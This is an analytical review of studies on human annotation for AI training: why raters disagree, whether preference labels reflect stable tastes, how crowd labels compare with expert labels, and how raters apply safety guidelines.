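| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or nonsensical output | 14% | 24% |

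Raters sometimes disagree because a prompt is underspecified. For example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a server and described its strengths. In the other, it displayed a command line and waited for input. Both answers did what the user asked. Raters can also split over length. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer went through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

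The two datasets differ most on refusals, probably because MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. (Unclear safety rules cause disagreements of their own, which the section on safety guidelines covers.)

The coders agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement. When their full sets of causes had to match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, and only the MultiPref value reaches Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The samples were also small. With 50 pairs, a frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

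Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. The coding only partly supports this. It shows that the two necklace answers differ in length and that raters split over them, but it can't show that the people who chose the short answer generally like short answers or would choose it again.

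### What a reward model learns from a split vote

After a majority vote, a pair that split the raters three to one has the same label as a unanimous pair. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such labels and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The models scored one answer above the other by about as much on pairs where raters had split as on pairs where they had agreed.

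The researchers also tested whether a small gap between the two reward scores could indicate that a pair was contested. If it could, a pair on which raters had significant opposing preferences would usually have a smaller gap than a pair on which they agreed. The contested pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% of the time on HelpSteer2, slightly less often than chance. For two larger public reward models, the figures on MultiPref were 49% and 40%.

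Training on every rater's label made the model's predictions less confident in general, but no better at identifying contested pairs. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the average probability it gave to its chosen answer fell from 79% to 67%. In theory, this training should help identify contested pairs, because equal scores are the best fit when raters split evenly.

A different design worked somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict each answer's average reward and how widely raters' opinions of it would vary. It ranked the contested pair correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard model. If the splits came only from random slips, no model could learn to predict them, so some must depend on the answers themselves. Raters may differ in taste on those pairs, or they may all find them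 hard.

Using a language model as judge instead of a reward model doesn't solve the problem. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs with diverging preferences (74%) as on those with high agreement (73%).

### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The argument comes from survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. He concluded that they had answered without having an opinion.

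A test of this idea needs raters who have judged the same item more than once, and most preference datasets have none. Ghafouri and colleagues found repeated or similar items in two datasets:

- **PRISM**, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe, has ratings from 1,500 people in conversation with 21 language models. They rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it.
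- **PluriHarms**, from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, has 150 prompts. The same 100 crowdworkers rated all of them from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, according to their own values.

The PRISM and PluriHarms datasets consist of scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

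These percentages overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply more. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings concern only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored that prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, so about 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies" appear to be sensible distinctions.

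The three remaining pairs of prompts are a fairer test because both prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. In these pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in other words.

For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the search to cases where the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. This left 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings, with an average difference of 35 points. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases, including every one that involved a greeting or small talk. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply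 about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

Forty-four cases is a small sample, and three of them may come from the greeting, since three scores make three pairs. The researchers also picked the cases because the scores differed, so the sample can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items. Some raters may have scored two copies of a reply on one screen, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two replies from the same model together, and a short reply could easily come out the same twice. In those cases, different scores would suggest carelessness more than a changing preference. Kirk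 and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

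A careful rater can appear inconsistent by this measure, because Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly dangerous, and scores should therefore vary within a theme. They also chose mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and a difference of that size will move many borderline prompts above 50.

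The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent half. If all 150 prompts were included, 17 flips is 11%. The published 18.6% would fit either the two counts added together, out of 150, or 17 flips among about 91 prompts. Either way, the choice of raters changes some labels, but the result doesn't show that the remaining raters' labels are better.

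Developers can't easily avoid the problem by screening raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and other characteristics predicted inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters, and none had a clear effect. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency, and differences between raters for only about a tenth. The differences between themes may again partly reflect how varied their prompts were.

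### Stable tastes or judgments made up on the spot

Both readings predict that raters will disagree with each other, but they make different predictions about repeated observations of the same rater.

| Test | If raters have different tastes | If raters make up judgments on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same person the same pair days later | Usually the same choice | Often a different choice |
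| Compare agreement with oneself and agreement with others | People agree with themselves much more | Little difference |
| Predict a person's labels from their earlier ones | Earlier labels help | Earlier labels help little |
| Change the wording but keep the meaning | Little effect | Judgments shift |

The most useful test of how much taste contributes to disagreement is to compare how often raters agree with themselves and with each other, because everything except taste can also make one person judge the same pair differently twice. If raters agree with each other 65% of the time and with themselves 90% of the time, taste explains much of the disagreement. If they agree with themselves only 68% of the time, it explains little.

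*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had crowdworkers compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Two people with identical tastes who were equally inconsistent would agree only 68% of the time, so raters could agree at the rates of around 70% found in the older OpenAI studies without differing in taste. But only ten people repeated comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 points, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

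Raters can be more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, they gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty crowdworkers picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 trials, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. The crowdworkers missed the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised features of the rejected answer. One participant rejected an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then defended it as specific and accurate, although it contained plain errors.

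This fits the idea that people build their reasons on the spot, but it is weaker evidence about the choices themselves, because a person can forget which answer they picked and still pick the same one next time. The page showed only one answer, without its original letter, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text. Some of their explanations still matched the answer they had actually chosen.

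The best evidence for stable differences between raters comes from PluriHarms, one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used to argue the opposite. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it had only the group's average scores. A person's other scores would not help if people made up every score on the spot. But some of the improvement may come simply from learning who scores everything high, and an error of 20 points leaves much unexplained. Demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

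So the same people can have lasting differences and still be swayed by wording. Raters may also interpret the instructions differently, which repeating the question can't detect. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would make the same choices again and seem to have different tastes, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

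### Asking for a score or a choice

Raters chose between answers in MultiPref and scored them in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had the higher kappa, but the two datasets also had different answers and different raters, so the gap may not come from the format. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared the two formats on the same 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two computer science students, from a group of 33, judged each pair. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer or said that neither was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

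Agreement was similar whether raters scored responses or chose between them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that two students agreed on 59% of pairs when they chose directly and 54% when their scores were converted into preferences. Weighted kappa was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for scores. A developer therefore can't expect to fix low agreement by switching between formats.

The format affected which pairs raters strongly disagreed on. The lists of such pairs from the two formats were mostly different, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical lists. This is some evidence against the idea that fixed tastes explain most splits, because a pair that divides people over length should do so in both formats. However, with only two raters per pair, one careless label can put a pair on either list, so the overlap would be fairly low in any case.

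The study also allows a rough comparison of students' agreement with themselves and with each other. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time, almost the same as the 59% agreement between two students who both chose directly. The gap is larger in weighted kappa, which here treats a tie as a near miss and was 0.50 within a student and about 0.40 between students. Differences in taste between students seem to play some part, but much of the disagreement also appears within a single student's judgments. The change of format may have lowered the within-student figures, since someone can give two answers the same score and still pick one when asked to choose.

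A cleaner test would show raters the same pairs twice in the same format. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that each rater judge 5–8% of their items twice, in different sessions if possible, and estimate that this would add 5–10% to labeling costs.

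## Expert and crowd labels compared on the same items

When experts and crowdworkers label the same items, differences in item difficulty can't explain a gap between them. But when their labels differ, someone still has to decide which is right. Some researchers treat the expert's label as correct, some ask an AI model to decide, and some only count the disagreements. In one experiment, the researchers planted errors in the answers being labeled, so they knew in advance which answers were wrong.

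### Preference pairs without an answer key

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups compare 209 pairs of answers in areas such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group were highly educated in-house staff who had gone through several rounds of training in the labeling task. The paper calls them experts, though they were not necessarily professionals in any of the subjects. The other group were outside annotators from the general public. For each pair, a group could prefer either answer or call a tie.

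The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and preferred opposite answers on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other didn't. Yan and colleagues don't report how often members of the same group agreed, so the 70% doesn't show that the groups differed. For comparison, two OpenAI researchers who judged summaries in 2020 agreed on 73% of pairs, excluding ties.

The team used GPT-4 as a judge to find out which group was better. The team's product managers picked 85 pairs, focusing on those where the groups had disagreed. GPT-4's judgments matched the in-house annotators' labels on 64% of these pairs and the outside annotators' labels on 44%.

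This lead was measured only on pairs where the two groups disagreed, so it leaves out the pairs on which they agreed and may both have been wrong. It also exaggerates the difference over the whole dataset. Even if GPT-4 were always right and the 85 pairs were typical disputes, a 20-point lead on the 30% of pairs in dispute would be a lead of only 6 points overall.

It is unclear how many of the 85 pairs were disputed. GPT-4 can match at most one group on a disputed pair, so if all 85 were disputed, the two percentages could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 108%. Yan and colleagues also report that the in-house annotators differed from both GPT-4 and the outside annotators in 9% of cases. If all three percentages refer to the same 85 pairs, the two groups must have given the same verdict on at least 62% of them.

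GPT-4 is also a doubtful standard because its preferences differ from people's. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that it favored longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers or experts did. In their data, GPT-4 and another model, Claude-1, had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.14 with any group of people. If the in-house annotators had learned in training to reward detail, GPT-4 would tend to agree with them whether or not the detailed answers were better.

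The MultiPref dataset allows a much larger comparison. Each pair has four raters, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that two had a graduate degree in a relevant subject and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Zhang and colleagues treated all four as a single group when they studied disagreement.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowdworker labels on the same pairs. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so there was often no shared expert label to compare with the crowdworkers' labels. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs (28%) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Jha had no standard of correctness, so the figures don't show which group was right.

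Random error could produce nearly all of these rates, even though they seem high for pairs on which each side was unanimous. Suppose every rater, expert or crowdworker, gives a pair its right label (A, B or a tie) two-thirds of the time and each of the wrong labels one-sixth of the time.

| | If all raters are equally good | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 50% | 50.1% |
| Both groups are unanimous | 25% | 27.6% |
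| Unanimous groups give different labels | 20% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous groups name opposite winners | up to 10% | 9.2% |

This model is too simple, because real pairs differ in difficulty. Unanimous pairs are mostly easy, and on easy pairs random error would cause fewer conflicts than the table assumes. Some of the 23.6% may therefore reflect a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. A better test, which Jha doesn't report, would regroup the four raters into two mixed groups, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed groups contradicted each other just as often, expertise would not explain the conflicts.

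The paper compares two kinds of expert on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with AI models. The benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited judged some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The rate between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref was almost the same, although the tasks and models were different.

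Jha also had three open-weight language models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points on the pairs where the order of the answers didn't change the model's verdict. In Jha's planned main analysis, the difference was only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the models it could have been due to chance. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 had tended to agree more with the experts. The two studies used different judges, raters and pairs, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that agreement with an AI judge can't establish which group is better in general.

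Using crowdworkers instead of experts affected averages less than labels on single pairs. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by win rate and got the same order from expert and crowd labels. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, which matters only for models with similar win rates. Jha estimates a 28% chance that a switch would change the order of six models, and an 86% chance with ten models spread over the same range. A developer can therefore use crowd labels to tell a much better model from a worse one, even if experts would label many of the individual pairs differently.

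### One expert and a crowd vote on hate speech

Crowdworkers did well in a German study of hate speech labeling, a task close to safety labeling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected TikTok comments from the accounts of German political parties. Six Prolific workers decided whether comments were hostile to immigrants. Three or six of the workers labeled each of 1,200 comments, and their majority vote became the gold label. To check the gold labels, an expert in the subject then labeled 120 of these comments without seeing the workers' labels.

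The expert agreed with the workers' vote on 88.3% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3% where the workers were unanimous and 71.8% where they were split. Split comments accounted for 11 of the 14 disagreements.

The average kappa was 0.47 between pairs of workers and 0.65 between the expert and a single worker. Hakimi and colleagues argue that this difference justifies taking a majority vote. If each worker makes individual mistakes and the expert makes fewer, the expert should agree with the workers more than the workers agree with each other, and a vote should cancel many of the workers' mistakes.

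The two kappas exaggerate the difference because they come from different samples. By the crowd's labels, 32% of the comments in the expert's sample were hostile, compared with 22% in the full set, and a more even mix raises kappa for the same raw agreement. Raw agreement was 84.6% between the expert and a single worker, and 80.0% between two workers. But hostile comments were harder to judge, so the expert might have agreed with the workers slightly more often on a sample with fewer of them.

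If all errors were independent, these raw figures would imply, by the accuracy formula, that one worker was 89% accurate, the expert 95% and a majority of three workers 96%. The expert and the majority should then agree on about 92% of comments. They agreed on 88%, which is within the margin of error for 120 comments. So under the most favorable assumptions, a majority of three workers was about as accurate as one expert on these comments.

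The workers did this well only after Hakimi and colleagues had changed the question. In a pilot, ten other workers had the same written guidelines and simply decided whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.175, and the researchers saw that they disagreed about where criticism of immigration policy became an attack on immigrants. The main study asked workers first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Krippendorff's alpha for the final label was between 0.43 and 0.49. The new questions may not account for the whole improvement, because the researchers also dropped two of the eight workers they first recruited, one for failing attention checks and one for very low agreement.

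Some topics remained difficult even with two questions. Pairs of workers agreed on 95% of comments that cheered for the far-right party AfD, but on only 56% of comments about violent crime (a category with 16 comments). One worker labeled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the others each labeled between 18% and 33% of the ones they saw. On comments like these, the vote depends heavily on which three people take part.

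### Opinion labels and the models trained on them

Another way to judge labels is to train a model on them and test the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* did this with 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers, computer science students, a language model (Gemma 3) and a PhD student who served as the expert each produced a set of labels. For every set except the expert's, the researchers combined several labels per sentence by majority vote.

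The task had two versions. In the simpler one, raters picked the topics a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder one, they also marked the exact phrase the opinion was about. Two experienced annotators independently labeled a separate set of 924 sentences and then discussed their differences, and the researchers treated the resulting labels as correct. They scored the trained models on these sentences by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. They also used F1 to measure agreement between raters.

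| | Crowdworkers | Students | Language model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and opinions: agreement | 79 | 63 | 97 | one rater |
| Topics and opinions: score of trained model | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| With exact phrases: agreement | 32 | 51 | 90 | one rater |
| With exact phrases: score of trained model | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

The scores in the table are for a fine-tuned Llama model. On the simpler task, the source of the labels made little difference. Across all four methods tested, models with expert data scored at most 1.3 points higher than models with crowd data. On the harder task, they scored 5 to 13 points higher.

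Agreement was a poor predictor of how well the labels trained models. The students agreed least on the simpler task because two of them had misread the guidelines and marked topics as "neutral" when a sentence didn't mention them. Yet the students' data trained models as well as the crowdworkers' data did. The two who misread the guidelines seem to have worked on different batches, so two other students could outvote each of them. Gemma's labels agreed almost perfectly across five runs, but they produced the lowest Llama score on the simpler task and the third-best on the harder one.

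Voting is less useful when workers mark exact phrases, because at least two of them must give the same answer. If one worker marks "pizza", another "the pizza" and a third "pizza was delicious", no phrase has a majority, even though all three understood the sentence. The crowdworkers often marked too many words or split a phrase into single words, and their final dataset had noticeably fewer labels than the expert's.

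Some of the expert's advantage may come from the study's design. The expert, a PhD student, revised existing labels that the student had helped to curate, accepting 1,333 and changing or removing 102. Those labels and the test set came from the same research tradition and probably shared conventions about where a phrase begins and ends. A model trained on the expert's labels could score higher simply by learning these conventions. That would help a developer who wants to enforce a particular policy, but it isn't evidence that the expert understood the reviews better.

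### Factual errors in confident answers

A rater can usually recognize hostility or an opinion from the text alone, but a false statement may look true until someone checks it. Two experiments from 2023, using models that are now long out of date, tested whether crowdworkers notice factual errors.

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers checked each answer by hand, so the standard of correctness didn't depend on the raters' opinions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress, along with "Floga", an invented mix of flute-playing and yoga.

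On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 US crowdworkers compared 5,280 pairs of answers and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the same pairs. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the topics. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a higher rating means a better chance of winning.

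| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowdworkers rated answers with several major errors above answers that were correct but short, and slightly above correct answers with bad grammar. The experts ranked both pairs the other way round. According to the Elo formula, a crowdworker would prefer a correct answer to one of the same length with several major errors about 59% of the time, and an expert would about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The expert ratings are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons.

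Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 and crowdworkers to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 considerably better at penalizing factual errors but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. A separate accuracy rating doesn't help if the rater doesn't check the claims.

To study the effect of tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to answer either with authority or with caution, and hid these instructions from the raters. Prolific workers marked each answer for errors, and the researchers kept the most common of four labels. As a standard for comparison, the researchers labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They had designed the task and knew what the experiment was about, and they concede that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

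The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Combining four labels per answer didn't remove the effect of tone, as one would expect if tone pushed most of the workers in the same direction.

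Carelessness does not fully explain this. In a related experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues included answers to different questions, and raters scored these below the proper answers more than 97% of the time. The raters also agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64. But they marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers than in the proper ones, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

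Preference raters who give only an overall score have even less reason to check facts. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score. They couldn't tell whether an assertive tone raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive. If tone did raise the scores, training on such labels would teach a model to sound assertive.

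The exact ratings and error counts from 2023 don't apply to current models, but the weakness in the raters probably remains. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for example, a participant defended a plainly wrong explanation.

### A model that matches the crowd's average

Researchers now often compare crowdworkers with an AI judge instead of an expert. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 scored the assistants' answers with a rubric, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault. To check these scores, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 of the answers with nearly the same materials, about five workers per answer.

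The alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' mean score, but only 0.320 between a single worker and the mean of the other workers. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this supports the quality of AI judges relative to crowdworkers.

That conclusion needs care, because a rater with little random error will match a group's average rating better than most of the group's members do, even if that rater's judgment is no better than theirs. The German expert likewise agreed with the hate-speech workers more than they agreed with each other. Hakimi and colleagues took that as evidence for the crowd's vote, while Sturgeon and colleagues take their result as evidence for the model. Either may be right, but the same pattern would appear if an assistant's confident tone misled both the model and the workers.

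Sturgeon and colleagues doubt that the crowd is a suitable standard, writing that crowdworkers "are not a source of ground truth on assistant behavior". When they read through cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they usually sided with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. However, they had chosen o3 and written its rubric, and they don't say how many cases they read. They recommend that future studies use people with relevant expertise, such as teachers to judge whether an answer encourages learning. Without such labels, it is unclear whether o3 or the crowd was closer to an expert's view.

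In the German study, which had an expert's labels for comparison, the crowd vote matched the expert on 88.3% of the 120 comments and the model Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of its 29 disagreements with the expert, Qwen flagged a comment as hostile and the expert didn't. Some of these comments took a hard line on immigration policy without insulting immigrants, the distinction that had confused the workers in the pilot.

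### When crowd votes can replace an expert

Combined crowd votes can replace an expert only if the workers' errors cancel out. Two of the studies allow a direct check because they compared both single workers and combined labels with experts. *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (Łajewska and Balog, 2023) asked people to highlight the parts of a text that answered a search question. The reference highlights came from three PhD students who had trained for the task. The table gives this study's F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Mechanical Turk gives "Masters" status to workers with a record of good work.

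| Task and workers | Match with experts: one worker | Match with experts: majority |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Prolific | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Highlighting, Mechanical Turk masters | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Highlighting, Prolific | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Highlighting, ordinary Mechanical Turk workers | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Majority voting increased agreement with the experts for the groups that were already closer to them and slightly reduced it for the group that was furthest away. Masters cost $0.38 per paragraph and ordinary workers $0.36, so a single master was cheaper and more accurate than a majority vote among several ordinary workers.

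Łajewska and Balog then selected 15 workers, gave them feedback after every batch and let them discuss difficult cases in a shared chat. This coaching made the workers more consistent with each other. Their agreement reached 0.38 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.25 among the PhD students who served as experts. But their match with the students was 0.54, no better than that of the masters who had worked without coaching. The students' low agreement with one another limited how well anyone could match them.

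The number of votes a project needs depends on how often a single worker is right. If errors are independent, three workers who are each 89% accurate can match an expert who is 95% accurate, as in the hate-speech example. In Wu and Aji's test, a crowdworker preferred the correct answer to one with major errors only about 59% of the time, so it would take roughly 25 votes to match one expert at 83%. At the German study's price of about eight cents per label, those votes would cost around $2 per pair.

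Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes a worker has the same 59% chance of being right on every pair. Extra votes don't help on pairs where everyone guesses, and they make the wrong label more likely where a response's confident tone misleads most workers.

Crowd votes therefore substitute best for expert labels when a task has a few fixed options and the text contains everything a rater needs, as with the hate-speech comments and the simpler restaurant task. They are a weaker substitute when raters must produce an exact phrase, and weakest when raters would have to check facts. The studies are inconclusive about preference pairs because none of them had a standard for what counted as a correct expert label.

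A developer can also combine the two groups by sending an expert only the items on which the crowdworkers disagree. In the German sample, the expert would have labeled 39 comments instead of 120, and this would have caught 11 of the 14 disagreements between the expert and the crowd. The method catches the crowd's errors only when the workers are divided. If a false answer convinces every worker, the expert never sees it.

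## How raters follow and misread safety guidelines

Raters may give a wrong safety label because they misunderstand the guidelines, because the guidelines don't settle the case, or because they understand a rule but think it is mistaken. Developers need to know which reason applies, because retraining raters doesn't fix an unclear rule.

### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues, a team from Apple and Harvard, trace disagreements about safety labels to three sources, each with its own remedy.

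| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: the rater misunderstands or misperforms the task | A rater judges the user's message when the task is to judge the model's reply | Better training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity: the wording allows several readings | A ban on "offensive language" doesn't mention quotations in a lesson | A clearer policy |
| Value pluralism: raters have different views of harm | Two raters understand a rule about religious jokes but disagree about how harmful one is | Discussion of whose views the policy should follow |

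A majority vote discards the minority's labels whether those raters were careless, read a vague rule differently or saw a harm that others missed.

Ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule can mean choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that a model's outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A policy writer could define "equality" more precisely, but some raters would reject the definition. If they applied it anyway, their labels might match everyone else's even though they still disagreed with the policy.

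### Inferring a rater's rules from the labels

A developer could ask raters to explain every label, but this is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels alone, in four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** GPT-4o picked out the words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and model answers with safety labels. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
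2. **Mark the concepts in each text.** Software compared the meaning of each text with each concept and marked about ten concepts per text. The marks record that a text mentions a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful, because that is the rater's judgment.
3. **Fit a simple model to one rater's labels.** One version is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and the model complies". It predicts "safe" unless at least one rule applies. Another version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough.
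4. **Compare the rules with the experts'.** The researchers fit the same kind of model to the gold labels and look for rules that appear only in the rater's model.

The researchers tested the method mainly on language models acting as raters. Five language models labeled texts from BeaverTails and a second dataset, WildGuardMix, and the fitted models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of their labels on new texts. The researchers report accuracy above 80% in the abstract, but only 7 of the 20 figures for these raters reach that level. The rule lists found only 47% to 78% of the texts that a language model had labeled unsafe. On the datasets' original human labels, accuracy was about 90% for BeaverTails and 76% for WildGuardMix.

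In another test, GPT-4o played two raters, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models correctly showed this difference. GPT-4o also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a fitted model's prediction. For most edited texts, the original rater's new label matched the fitted model's new prediction, although some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fiction.

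These tests were easier than the method's intended use. The two invented raters differed on one large, obvious topic, while real raters may differ over tone or context. The accuracy tables cover language models and whole datasets, and don't show how well the method predicts one person's labels. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted models show what raters disagree about but not why.

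### What raters did with the DICES conversations

The researchers then applied the method to human ratings from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). All 123 raters, based in the US, answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. A single "yes" counted as an unsafe label.

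The gold labels came from in-house trust and safety experts. They define the guidelines for raters, so they are close to being task authors. One expert labeled each conversation and gave a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified the label.

The raters' majority vote differed from the experts' gold label on 34% of the conversations. The crowd said safe and the experts said unsafe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The researchers aimed for a sample with about as many unsafe conversations as safe ones. If exactly half of the gold labels were unsafe, the crowd's vote missed 60% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

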